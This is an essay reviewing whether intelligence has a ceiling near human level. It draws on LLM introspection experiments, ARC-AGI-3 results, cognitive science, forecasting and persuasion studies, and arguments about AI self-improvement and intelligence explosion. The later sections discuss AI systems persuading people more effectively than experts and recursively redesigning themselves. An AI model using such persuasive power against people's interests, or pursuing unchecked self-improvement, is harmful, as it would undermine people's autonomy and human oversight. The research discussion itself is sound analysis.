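Li and colleagues used a method from neuroscience to test a wider range of internal activity in Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They chose a direction in the space of possible activations and scored each sentence by how far along that direction it moved the model's activations. They showed the model many sentences labelled 1 or 0 according to this score, then asked it to label a new one. Accuracy improved with more examples. It was highest for a direction that tracked whether a sentence described moral or immoral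 behaviour, and lower for directions with no clear meaning.

This is weaker evidence of introspection, because a model could label sentences as moral or immoral by reading them, without consulting its activations. In a further test that partly avoids this problem, the researchers supplied the sentence and asked the model to raise or lower the activation while processing it. The models managed this to some extent, though much less than when they wrote their own sentences. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control only a small part of their activity. They cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by estimating that the sum was near 92, but described steps it had not used when asked how it got the answer.

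Access to the relevant information isn't always enough, either. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cannot determine how long its own reasoning is. The model can read that reasoning back as text, so a missing connection probably doesn't explain the failure.

### New design or new training?

If ordinary training can produce self-monitoring in an ordinary transformer, then a program can learn self-monitoring, and its appearance is not evidence that a new design raises the ceiling. The experiments so far mostly suggest that ordinary training can produce it.

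The clearest evidence comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which repeats the injection test on open models. The developers of one of these models, OLMo, published copies from each stage of its training, so the researchers could see when the ability appeared. The stages include *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a network learns to imitate example answers, and *preference training*, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers to the same request.

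| Training after pre-training | Correct detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then preference training | +9.8 points |
| Preference training alone | +8.4 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then preference training with better and worse swapped | −21.8 points |

All four have the same network architecture. Preference training made the difference, and no particular subject had to appear in the training pairs. Lindsey also found no net introspective ability in the models he tested that had only pre-training. The larger models in *Mind the Gap* could already filter their own answers after pre-training alone. Checking therefore arises earlier than introspection, which is another reason to treat the two as separate abilities.

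Training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed a pattern of activity that makes Google's Gemma 3 refuse requests, the model detected 63.8% of injections, up from 10.8%, but its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect a model's trained reluctance to talk about itself more than a limit of its design.

Anthropic's later *A global workspace in language models* (2026) makes a similar point about a more elaborate structure. According to global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors, and we become aware of information when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. In the paper's example, brain circuits adjust a reader's posture without the reader noticing, but the reader can describe and reason about a plan to go shopping. Many neuroscientists link the workspace to signals that loop back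 and forth between brain regions, but a transformer has no such loops within a single pass.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues reported that ordinary transformers nevertheless have something similar. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they measured which changes in the model's activations would make it more likely to say that word now or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. This let them read off a short list of unspoken words at each point in the model's work. When they suppressed this part of the activity, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

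After post-training, some of these words suggested self-monitoring. "BUT" appeared when the researchers made a model begin a reply that went against its preferences, and "damn" appeared when it was told to suppress a thought and failed. These examples don't show that the model used the signal to correct anything. A training experiment gives better evidence that the activity affects behaviour. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, and removing the newly trained activity largely undid the improvement.

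Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their workspace lacks several features of the brain's, including the loops and clearly separate processors. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache questioned the team while it was still writing its report, and the team revised the report partly in response (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). The transformer's design may still have helped the workspace form. Its designers made every layer read from and write to one shared set of numbers, which is a natural place for a workspace, and training then filled it.

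Critics of Chollet can also reply that even if one design can learn some self-monitoring, another might do better, since a detection rate of 20% leaves plenty of room for improvement. None of these experiments changed the network architecture while holding the training constant, so they provide little evidence about whether transformers have a lower ceiling on self-monitoring than other designs.

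In a transformer, a late layer's results can reach the early layers only through the word the model writes. This may explain some of the failures in Lindsey's experiments. When he injected "amphitheaters" into a late layer, the model denied detecting anything, wrote the word by accident, and only then remarked that this was odd. To test whether a more direct route helps, researchers could compare a transformer with a network that also passes late results straight back to the early layers, giving both the same text, preference pairs and amount of computation. They would measure how many of its own errors each network corrects on unfamiliar problems, because a network that detects an injected thought may still fail to correct a wrong answer.

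If the ordinary transformer caught up with more training, the original gap would have been due to training or efficiency. If it stayed behind at every size and amount of training the researchers could test, that would be evidence that its design limits it more than the other network's design does. Both networks should be allowed to write a chain of thought. If that closed the gap, the new connection would reduce how much the network needs to write but would not make new corrections possible.

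## Whether humans are near the maximum, and whether tools supply the rest

The experiments so far compared machines with one another, but Chollet's conclusion that little room remains above human level also depends on two premises about people. The first is that people already learn about as efficiently as anything could. If that is wrong, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person, even by Chollet's definition. The second is that people can use tools to get most of a machine's other advantages, in speed, working memory and recall. If that is wrong, a machine that learned no more efficiently than a person could still do things that people can't do with any tool.

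### A machine that needs half the moves

The most direct evidence on the first premise comes from Chollet's own game benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which counts each player's moves. ARC Prize compared GPT-6 Astra with the median tested human in September 2026. Using the harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, Astra needed fewer moves on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the benchmark's launch, ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves even after machines could finish the games, because it thought machines would have to explore more.

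The median covers only people who finished the level, so Astra was compared with the more successful players. The best possible player would need no more moves than Astra did, which puts an upper limit on how efficient the median finisher was. If the median finisher takes 100 moves and Astra takes 48, the finisher is at most 48% as efficient as the best possible player. On this measure, the median finisher is far from the optimum, which Chollet compares to a perfectly round ball.

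The conditions of the test explain some of the difference. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 members of the public, not selected for any skill, took part at a testing centre in San Francisco. The foundation paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games on average. After 20 minutes on a game they got a prompt to finish, and after 30 they had to stop. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes, and each game has at least six levels, so they typically spent little more than a minute on a level. With so little time, pressing a key to see what it does is often better than working it out first. Astra could think for as long as it liked before each move, because thinking doesn't count towards the score. The players also had no scratch pad.

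People given a free afternoon, a notebook and a reward for saving moves might do much better. Testing this would bear on both premises, since a notebook is the kind of tool Chollet has in mind. For now, the 48% figure describes ordinary people in a hurry, and the best human players may be much closer to the limit.

The comparison also leaves out everything Astra learned before its first move, because the move count covers the experience term in Chollet's formula but not the priors. ARC Prize warns that unlimited priors or training data let developers "buy" skill. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model partly to large investments in pre-training and reinforcement learning. Meta trained Llama 3, an open model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A person who hears and reads 10 million words a year has met 200 million by age 20, or about one word for every 75,000 tokens in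 Llama 3's training data.

Such training affected how earlier models played. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the two models kept interpreting new games as old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. A game about combining keys, for example, was mistaken for Breakout. These comparisons mostly did harm, because the models wasted moves testing them. But a better model might use the same knowledge to find the right comparison, and would then save moves that a person has to use for exploration.

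Practice on generated games that resemble the benchmark could save moves too. *ARC-AGI-3* says the official leaderboard will try to discount such preparation, but outsiders can't tell from a score how much of it took place.

As with Chollet's formula, the answer depends on whether we count the finished model or the whole training process as the learner. The finished model already learns these games in about half as many moves as the median person who finished them. Chollet can defend the first premise only by counting the whole training process, which took vastly more data than a person needs (if we don't count evolution as part of the person's experience). Even then, people's large lead over today's machines doesn't show that people are close to the maximum.

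### What the brain's history and physics suggest

People look extremely intelligent next to other animals. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* suggests judging them instead on a scale that runs from zero to whatever is physically possible. Nobody knows where that scale ends, but how the human brain evolved may indicate whether its evolution stopped near a limit.

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that people differ from other animals mainly in degree. They propose that genetic changes increased the brain's overall capacity to process information and share it among systems such as memory, attention and learning. They think this explains differences between species and some features of how children develop. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* contrasts their account with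 "silver bullet" theories, which attribute human intelligence to a single ability such as social reasoning or tool use.

A difference in degree can still produce a new ability. For example, *Uniquely Human Cognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, says that an animal that remembers fewer than four items cannot recognise the pattern ABAB. This is true if the animal has to see the whole pattern at once, but an animal that already knew the rule could manage with three items by comparing each new one with the one two places before it. A small memory may therefore hinder discovering a pattern more than checking for one.

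If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, human intelligence came from enlarging something that apes also have. Evolution could have stopped the enlargement for reasons unrelated to any ceiling on intelligence, such as the energy a brain uses or the width of the birth canal. This makes it less likely that humans are near the maximum. Their account gives less support to critics who stress design, because the human brain would be an example of what more resources can do within roughly the same design.

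Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that human and animal minds are separated by a sharp break, not a difference in degree, in the ability to reason systematically about relations, including relations between relations. In one standard test of this ability, an animal sees two identical shapes and then chooses between another identical pair and a mismatched pair, both made of new shapes. To choose correctly, the animal has to match the relation "same", because none of the new shapes match the original ones.

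If Penn and colleagues are right, a change in design once greatly changed what minds could do. Another might do the same, but the first doesn't show that a second is possible. If a mind that can represent any relation can already represent everything there is to understand, the first may even have been the last one possible.

Researchers have not settled which account is correct. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a reply to Penn and colleagues, argues that the gap looks wide only because all closely related hominids have died out, and that it is premature to attribute everything to one trait. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of the brain region most involved in planning, partly supports each side. It finds a continuum of functions from monkeys to people, with much better working memory in people, but also reports that one part of the region has grown greatly in people,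 apparently along with more abstract thinking. None of these works estimates how far people are from the maximum.

Physical limits give the first premise more support. The brain makes up 2% of a person's weight but uses 20% of the energy the body spends at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011). Much of that energy goes on sending signals along axons, the fibres that connect nerve cells. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40%. Thinner axons save energy and space, but axons that are too thin fire by accident. The brain's thinnest axons probably misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than a hundred times a second. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, concludes that axons in the cortex are close to the physical limit.

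Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead, which fits Chollet's ball analogy. The article also cites the biologist Gerhard Roth, who points out that the circuits behind vision, navigation and memory for events have the same basic arrangement in bees, octopuses, crows and mammals, even though their brains are very different. The article takes this convergence as a sign that there may be little left to improve.

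These are limits on brains made of nerve cells. *Evolution of the human brain* likewise says that neural architecture and signal-processing time limit what a brain can do, so a different architecture could have a different limit. One such change evolved in primates. In most mammals, larger brains have larger nerve cells, but in primates the cells hardly grow with brain size. According to Scientific American, a rodent with as many nerve cells as a person would need a 45-kilogram brain, while a human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms. Engineers can go further and abandon nerve cells altogether, which evolution cannot do.

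The physical evidence also concerns how much information a brain can handle and how fast, and Chollet counts speed and working memory as separate from intelligence. To use this evidence for the first premise, he would need to connect the width of an axon to the number of examples a person needs to learn something, and none of these works does that.

### Universal explainers and better equipment

The physicist David Deutsch holds a stronger version of the second premise than Chollet does. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers", meaning they can come to understand anything that can be understood. He reasons that any general-purpose computer can run every program that another can, given enough time and memory, and that a person with pencil and paper can follow a program's instructions too. If thinking is a kind of computation, another mind could be faster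 than ours or have more memory, but people can gain speed and memory by building computers.

This argument shows that people can carry out any program, but not that they can understand it. The man in Searle's Chinese Room follows every instruction correctly without learning any Chinese. Similarly, someone could work through each step of a superior mind's reasoning and still not know why it succeeded. Deutsch could answer that this person can study the steps until the explanation becomes clear. That will work if some explanation is short enough for a person to grasp, but the universality of computers does not guarantee one.

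A related argument is that future machines would be "super-equipped" rather than superintelligent. It rests on a list of eight ways for a system to deal with limited resources, missing information or conflicting demands, such as reallocating effort or reinterpreting what it knows. On this view, the eight cover every possibility, so a machine with more speed and memory would only use the same methods on a larger scale.

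Even if the list is complete, it doesn't imply a ceiling near human level. A mouse also has to reallocate effort and reinterpret what it sees, so it would be using items from the same list as a mathematician. Engineers can build any digital computer from a single type of logic gate, yet some programs play much better chess than others. Ability depends on how a system combines its basic operations, and the argument sets no limit on that.

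In the super-equipped argument, a result also does not count as intelligent if nobody could ever explain it to a person. This makes part of the conclusion true by definition. A chess engine's move can win the game even if nobody can explain it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends the opposite view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He separates speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but faster, from quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He argues for the second kind partly by comparing humans with other animals. Running a chimpanzee's brain a thousand times faster would presumably not produce a physicist, because the chimpanzee lacks some abilities that physics requires. People may also lack abilities that another mind could have, and would have trouble noticing what they lack.

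Deutsch can reply that the comparison fails because people are universal explainers and chimpanzees are not. If people had crossed a threshold that other animals have not, we would expect the sharp break that Penn and colleagues describe. But if human minds are enlarged versions of ape minds, as Cantlon and Piantadosi think, it is harder to see why the last enlargement would have made everything understandable.

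Tools may also have helped to create the human abilities that these arguments start from. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, accepts that animals cannot reason about relations as people do, but asks whether external systems of symbols produced the difference. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* finds that sign sequences made by early hunter-gatherers in Europe could carry about as much information as the earliest stage of the script that became cuneiform, but clearly less than its later stages. The script improved over a few centuries, presumably too short a time for the brain to have changed much.

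This supports the second premise, since people seem to gain a lot from tools. But it also makes the premise harder to combine with Chollet's separation of intelligence from equipment, because if learning a notation makes a person better at learning other things, some of the equipment has become part of the intelligence.

### What a notebook leaves undone

Towell objects to the second premise on the grounds that the limit that matters is how many things a person can consider together, and storage doesn't raise it. Towell accepts that a notebook provides storage and a database provides perfect recall, but argues that someone who writes 500 variables in a notebook still has to think about how they relate "7 at a time".

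The number seven comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. It is roughly how many digits or words people can repeat after hearing them once, partly by rehearsing them silently and grouping them. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that made rehearsal and grouping difficult, and estimated the underlying capacity at about four items. A 2005 experiment by Graeme Halford and colleagues tested something closer to what Towell means. They asked people to interpret graphs of several interacting variables, which they had to consider together. People were less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five.

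The lower estimate narrows Towell's bottleneck and so supports the objection. But Cowan's four items are "chunks", and each chunk can contain several pieces of information. Someone who recognises the FBI and the CIA can hold the letters F, B, I, C, I and A as two items instead of six. Training and good notation let people fit more into each chunk, so the limit is not a fixed number of variables.

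Towell also claims that a pattern involving many variables at once is "invisible to you, even with perfect external storage" if no group of seven shows any trace of it. Such patterns exist. Suppose a wall has 500 switches, and a lamp is on whenever an odd number of ten particular switches are up. Every night for 600 nights, someone sets all the switches at random and records the settings and whether the lamp was on. No group of seven switches gives any information about the lamp, and neither do nine of the right ten. There are about 2.5 × 10^20 possible groups of ten to check.

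A person who knows some algebra can find the ten switches anyway. Each night's record is an equation, and combining the equations eventually leaves only one answer. This takes very roughly 500^3, or 125 million, small steps, each of which fits easily in working memory. At one step a second, the work would take about four years. So with storage and a good method, a person can find a pattern that doesn't show up in any small group of variables.

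The person still has to guess what kind of pattern to look for, as with ABAB, and the method needs clean data. If the lamp also came on at random on some nights, the algebra would fail, and nobody knows a fast way for people or machines to find the switches then.

### AlphaFold one triple at a time

Towell's main example of a problem that doesn't fit through the human bottleneck is predicting a protein's shape, which DeepMind's AlphaFold does. A protein is a chain of small molecules called residues, usually a few hundred, that folds into a particular shape. Towell says that the shape depends on all the residues at once and that nobody can break the problem into small pieces without losing the answer. He attributes AlphaFold's success to considering the whole network of residues simultaneously.

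AlphaFold 2, the 2021 version, breaks the problem into small pieces. It keeps a table of its current estimates of how each pair of residues is related, and improves each estimate by adding up the evidence from every possible third residue. For example, if residues A and C are both close to B, they can't be far from each other. The program also uses related proteins from other species, because residues that tend to mutate together are often in contact.

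One round of this is not enough to find the shape. The main part of the network has 48 blocks, each of which goes through the triples four times, and the program normally runs the whole network four times. Information about one pair therefore spreads gradually to all the others. Because every step is ordinary arithmetic on a few numbers, which a person could do with a pencil, AlphaFold is a poor example of a problem that can't be decomposed.

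The clerk would need a very long time, though. A protein with 400 residues has 400^3, or 64 million, ordered triples, and the clerk would have to go through them 4 × 48 × 4 times, which is about 49 billion visits. At one visit a second this would take nearly 1,600 years, but each visit involves many multiplications, so it would take far longer.

Part of Towell's objection still holds, because after finishing the calculation the clerk would know the protein's shape but probably not understand why it has that shape. The reasons are spread over tens of millions of weights and a table of 160,000 pairs, and there may be no accurate summary that fits into four chunks. Biologists can still check the answer in the laboratory, but Towell worries more about systems that give advice nobody can check in this way.

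AlphaFold also depended on human work at every stage. People designed the network and trained it on well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had measured, so Chollet could reasonably call it an external cognitive tool.

### Possible in principle and feasible in practice

People could in principle carry out any calculation a machine can, as Deutsch says, but most calculations that interest AI researchers are far too long for a person to finish. At one step a second, a person would need about 32 million years to do 10^15 steps, while a modern AI chip can do that many simple operations in seconds. Even reading a million words of notes once takes a person about 67 hours at 250 words a minute.

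People can hand such calculations to a computer, and Bostrom grants that this greatly extends what they can do. He distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it can do by first building other systems. By the second standard, people already match any superintelligence if they are able to build one. So Deutsch and Bostrom can agree about what people could eventually bring about, but they still disagree about whether people could understand it, and no finding in computer science or biology has settled that question.

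They can also agree that tools don't put people on equal terms with machines, because machines can use tools too. ARC Prize tested Astra in a setting where it could write and run its own code. For one maze game, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols. It checked the programs' predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize describes results from this setting as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

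By the same standard, a biologist who uses AlphaFold is part of a combined system, and how much of the thinking the biologist does depends on the tool. A person with a notebook does all the reasoning, while a person with a calculator chooses the method and the machine carries it out. AlphaFold has learned a method that nobody could have written down. If the tool is a general AI system that also chooses which questions to ask, the second premise amounts only to the claim that people can use AI. That may well be true, but it is not evidence that AI can be only slightly more intelligent than the people using it.

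## The limits each view predicts for advanced AI

If Chollet is right that intelligence has a ceiling and that people are already close to it, machines could still become faster than people, remember more and work in greater numbers, but they would learn only slightly more from each example. If his critics are right, a machine with a new design could learn from far fewer examples than any person needs, or solve problems in ways that no person could understand with any tools. The table lists Chollet's position as the bounded-efficiency view and his critics' position as the design view.

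| | Bounded-efficiency view | Design view | Evidence against bounded efficiency | Evidence against the design view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning speed on new tasks | Machines draw level with the best human learners, then improve only slightly | New designs need far fewer examples than people do | A machine with no more training than a person learns unfamiliar tasks from a tenth of the examples | Very different designs all level off near the best human learners |
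| Tasks dominated by chance | Small gains once a system has used all the available information | Same prediction | Large, repeated gains from the same information | The same evidence |
| Problems with many interacting parts | People with tools and enough time can solve and understand them too | People can't understand some of the solutions, whatever their tools | Experts study a machine's solution for years and still can't explain why it works | Experts eventually find a short explanation for every such solution |
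| Self-improvement | Redesigns improve learning less and less, while speed and numbers keep growing | Some redesigns bring large new gains in learning | Later redesigns help as much as early ones | Each redesign helps less than the last, even with more resources |
| Human ability to follow the results | Too many results to read, but an expert with enough time can follow any one of them | Too many results to read (same prediction), and nobody can follow some of them | People can't predict a machine's errors even after long study of its explanations | Experts can always follow the machine's reasoning once it slows down and explains |

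The evidence on the first row is still ambiguous. In unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many moves as the median human who finished, but only after vastly more training.

### Superintelligence at human efficiency

Even a strict ceiling on efficiency would allow superintelligence by some definitions. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper by Genewein, Franklin, Legg, Hutter and others at Google DeepMind, uses the word for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually every task. Its rough standard for such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

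Genewein and colleagues argue that millions of copies of a human-level system, each running much faster than a person, could amount to a superintelligence even if no single copy were more intelligent than a person. Copying gives machines an advantage that doesn't depend on how efficiently they learn. A surgeon can't transfer her ten years of training to a colleague, but copies of an AI start with everything the original has learned. Genewein and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that AI will stop near human level, at least if we count groups of AI systems. They expect the cost of computing to set the limit.

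Adding more minds doesn't always help much, though. World chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Eliezer Yudkowsky attributes the crowd's loss to the slowness of human speech, which keeps people from combining their thinking. Copies of one AI could exchange much more than speech, including what each has learned, but nobody knows how well a million of them would work together.

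### Forecasting

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted a ceiling near human level for two tasks in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that chance causes much of the error in such tasks, and that people already make few other errors.

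Suppose the polls give a candidate a 70% chance of winning. Forecasters often score a prediction by the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% has an expected score of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Nobody with only the polls can do better. A forecaster who says 60% scores 0.22, so even a clear mistake costs very little.

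But the limit is lower for a forecaster who knows more. Suppose local news reports, which few people read, reveal whether the candidate is in a strong position (a 95% chance) or a weak one (45%), and the two are equally likely. The average chance is still 70%, but someone who reads the reports has an expected score of about 0.15. Some of what one forecaster attributes to chance is therefore due to missing information that another forecaster has.

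Skill already makes a large difference in human forecasting. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that "superforecasters", the best performers in forecasting contests, were as reliable 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 60 days ahead.

In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that its professional forecasters still led AI systems and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the best AI systems were level with superforecasters on its own benchmark. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with people third and fourth.

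These results show AI reaching the claimed ceiling, but they don't show it going higher. "Level" here means that the institute could not statistically distinguish the two groups, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains. The article, whose writer works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares the tournament wins to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. With hundreds of entrants, the winner of any one contest probably had some luck. The Cup also did not test AI against a trained team with its own tools, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

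The money that AI forecasters have made is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. That is equivalent to doubling the stake almost sixteen times. If a million gamblers each bet everything on sixteen fair coin flips, about fifteen of them would do at least as well. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, so a few people would make very large gains even without skill. Preseen's AI came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, so skill probably explains part of the developer's gain, but the size of the gain doesn't show how skilled the AI is.

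Telling the Future attributes the progress mostly to the amount of research an AI can do. In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This is like reading the local news in the election example, because the machine has more information and doesn't have to learn more from each piece. Chollet can therefore accept the results without changing his mind about efficiency. The author thinks the systems can still improve, since they can't open some web pages and sometimes misapply probability.

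AI also seems to trail the best people on conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought top superforecasters were still ahead but expected AI to improve gradually.

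### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion comes from much better controlled experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. They were randomly assigned to talk to a person or an AI and weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

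| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

(The shifts are relative to the control group. The lead over the coached debaters compares them only with the AI systems in the same experiment, so the two columns do not add up to the same total in every row.)

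The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by 1.0 point after coaching, which was not statistically significant. The AI systems shifted opinion by 13.9 points on average in the first two experiments, while the highest estimate for any individual person was 9.9.

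The fourth experiment measured donations. Each person received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

AI has therefore passed the best people tested at changing opinions by text, so their performance was not a ceiling on that task. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, and changing someone's view of a policy doesn't do that. Getting someone to give a few pence to charity comes closer because it costs the donor money, but many donors would say they were glad to give. The prediction is still untested in the cases that would matter most, such as persuading someone to hand over their savings.

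The effects also faded. Among people who responded to a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The source of AI's advantage matters for Chollet's argument. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They think the AI's advantage comes from how many factual claims it can make. Differences in that number accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders.

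Chollet could call this an advantage of speed without revising his ceiling. But the slowed-down AI still made about 12 factual claims per conversation, while the coached debaters made fewer than five. The debaters were equally persuasive, so they must have persuaded more with each claim or used something besides claims. People may even have been the more efficient persuaders in this setting. The tie doesn't show how efficient a persuader could be, since it compares people only with the AI models of 2025 and 2026.

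The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, so debaters could not paste in arguments prepared beforehand. With a file of ready-made paragraphs, they might have closed some of the gap in the first experiment, which would support Chollet's claim that people can borrow a machine's advantages.

### What Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed about in 2017

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argued that if solving problems depended mainly on the brain, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable and would take over the world. They don't, so he concluded that people's surroundings limit them more than their brains do. On this view, a superhuman AI in the same surroundings would achieve little more than a clever person.

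Yudkowsky answered that the smartest people have almost the same brain as everyone else, and that Einstein's was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster. He compares people to cars of one make and model with small differences in trim. This is his best point, because the variation among people shows only how much minds differ within one design. This argument does not show that a better design exists, so for that he relies on other comparisons, including AlphaGo Zero, which overtook all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself.

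AlphaGo Zero is a weaker precedent than Yudkowsky suggests. The rules of Go determine who won, so the program gets a reliable score after every game. There are no such rules for scoring a scientific theory or a plan for a company. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, meaning that self-improvement may stall unless systems can judge general ability quickly and accurately, including at levels above human. They regard it as one of the most plausible practical barriers.

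Chollet also argued that self-improving systems are already common and never explode. Better robots help build better robots, and larger empires can conquer more land, but other parts of each process become bottlenecks. He thought science, which uses its own results to make new discoveries, had progressed at a steady rate for decades. Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks. He largely agreed about the recent pace of science but blamed human bureaucracies, without giving evidence. If science has instead slowed because discoveries get harder, AI researchers will run into the same difficulty.

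Genewein and colleagues give computer chips as an example of that difficulty. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They think artificial researchers could make up for this, because the computing available for a given task has grown about tenfold a year, enough to run 18 times as many of them after a little over a year. But part of that growth comes from spending more. Better chips (1.5 times a year) and better algorithms (3 times a year) together give only 4.5 times a year, so with constant spending an 18-fold increase would take about two years. The extra researchers would also need computers to run experiments on, and some experiments take a long time however many researchers there are.

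Chollet's position has changed since 2017. His essay that year argued that the environment was the bottleneck, so people may have potential they can't use. In a 2026 post, he said that intelligence itself has a limit and that people are close to it. The claims are compatible, but evidence against one need not affect the other. For example, if an AI made great discoveries just by thinking faster, that would count against the essay without contradicting the post.

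### Tuning a design and replacing it

Chollet's essay also appealed to the No Free Lunch theorem, and part of Yudkowsky's answer shows how a system that redesigns itself differs from one that only improves its settings. Laplace's rule of succession predicts the next flip of a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives

chance of heads = (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about 67%. The rule can learn any bias, but it ignores the order of the flips. If the coin alternates perfectly, the rule keeps predicting about 50%, however many flips it counts.

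A self-improving system built on this rule could adjust its starting counts, which currently add one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. No adjustment would let it learn the alternation. Now suppose it redesigns itself to keep two tallies, one for flips that follow heads and one for flips that follow tails. After ten alternating flips, ending in tails, it has seen heads follow tails four times out of four, so it gives heads a chance of 5/6, or 83%. After a thousand flips, it gives over 99%. On an ordinary biased coin, it learns a little more slowly than the original rule, because each tally sees only some of the flips. (The two-tally rule is an illustration added here. Yudkowsky's own point is that a person notices such patterns and Laplace's rule does not.)

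Redesign doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. Suppose a system scores 60 on a design with a bound of 100, and each round of tuning closes half the gap. Its score rises to 80, 90 and 95, but never passes 100. If the system can also redesign itself, the bound might rise to 150, then 175, then 187.5, with each redesign adding half as much as the last. The bounds then approach 200 but never pass it, as Chollet would expect. If each redesign added 50 instead, the bounds would rise without limit.

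The time between redesigns matters too. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues point out that such growth would reach infinity in a finite time, but that in nature something always slows it first, producing an S-shaped curve. They say nobody knows when that would happen for AI research.

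They distinguish three ways in which AI could improve itself. "Genetic" improvement changes code or hardware designs. "Memetic" improvement adds knowledge, such as proofs, tools or training examples, as when AlphaZero taught itself board games with its design fixed. "Cooperative" improvement comes from specialisation within a group. Only genetic improvement can raise the limit on how intelligent a single system could become with the best possible data and enough computing, though many genetic changes just make a system more efficient.

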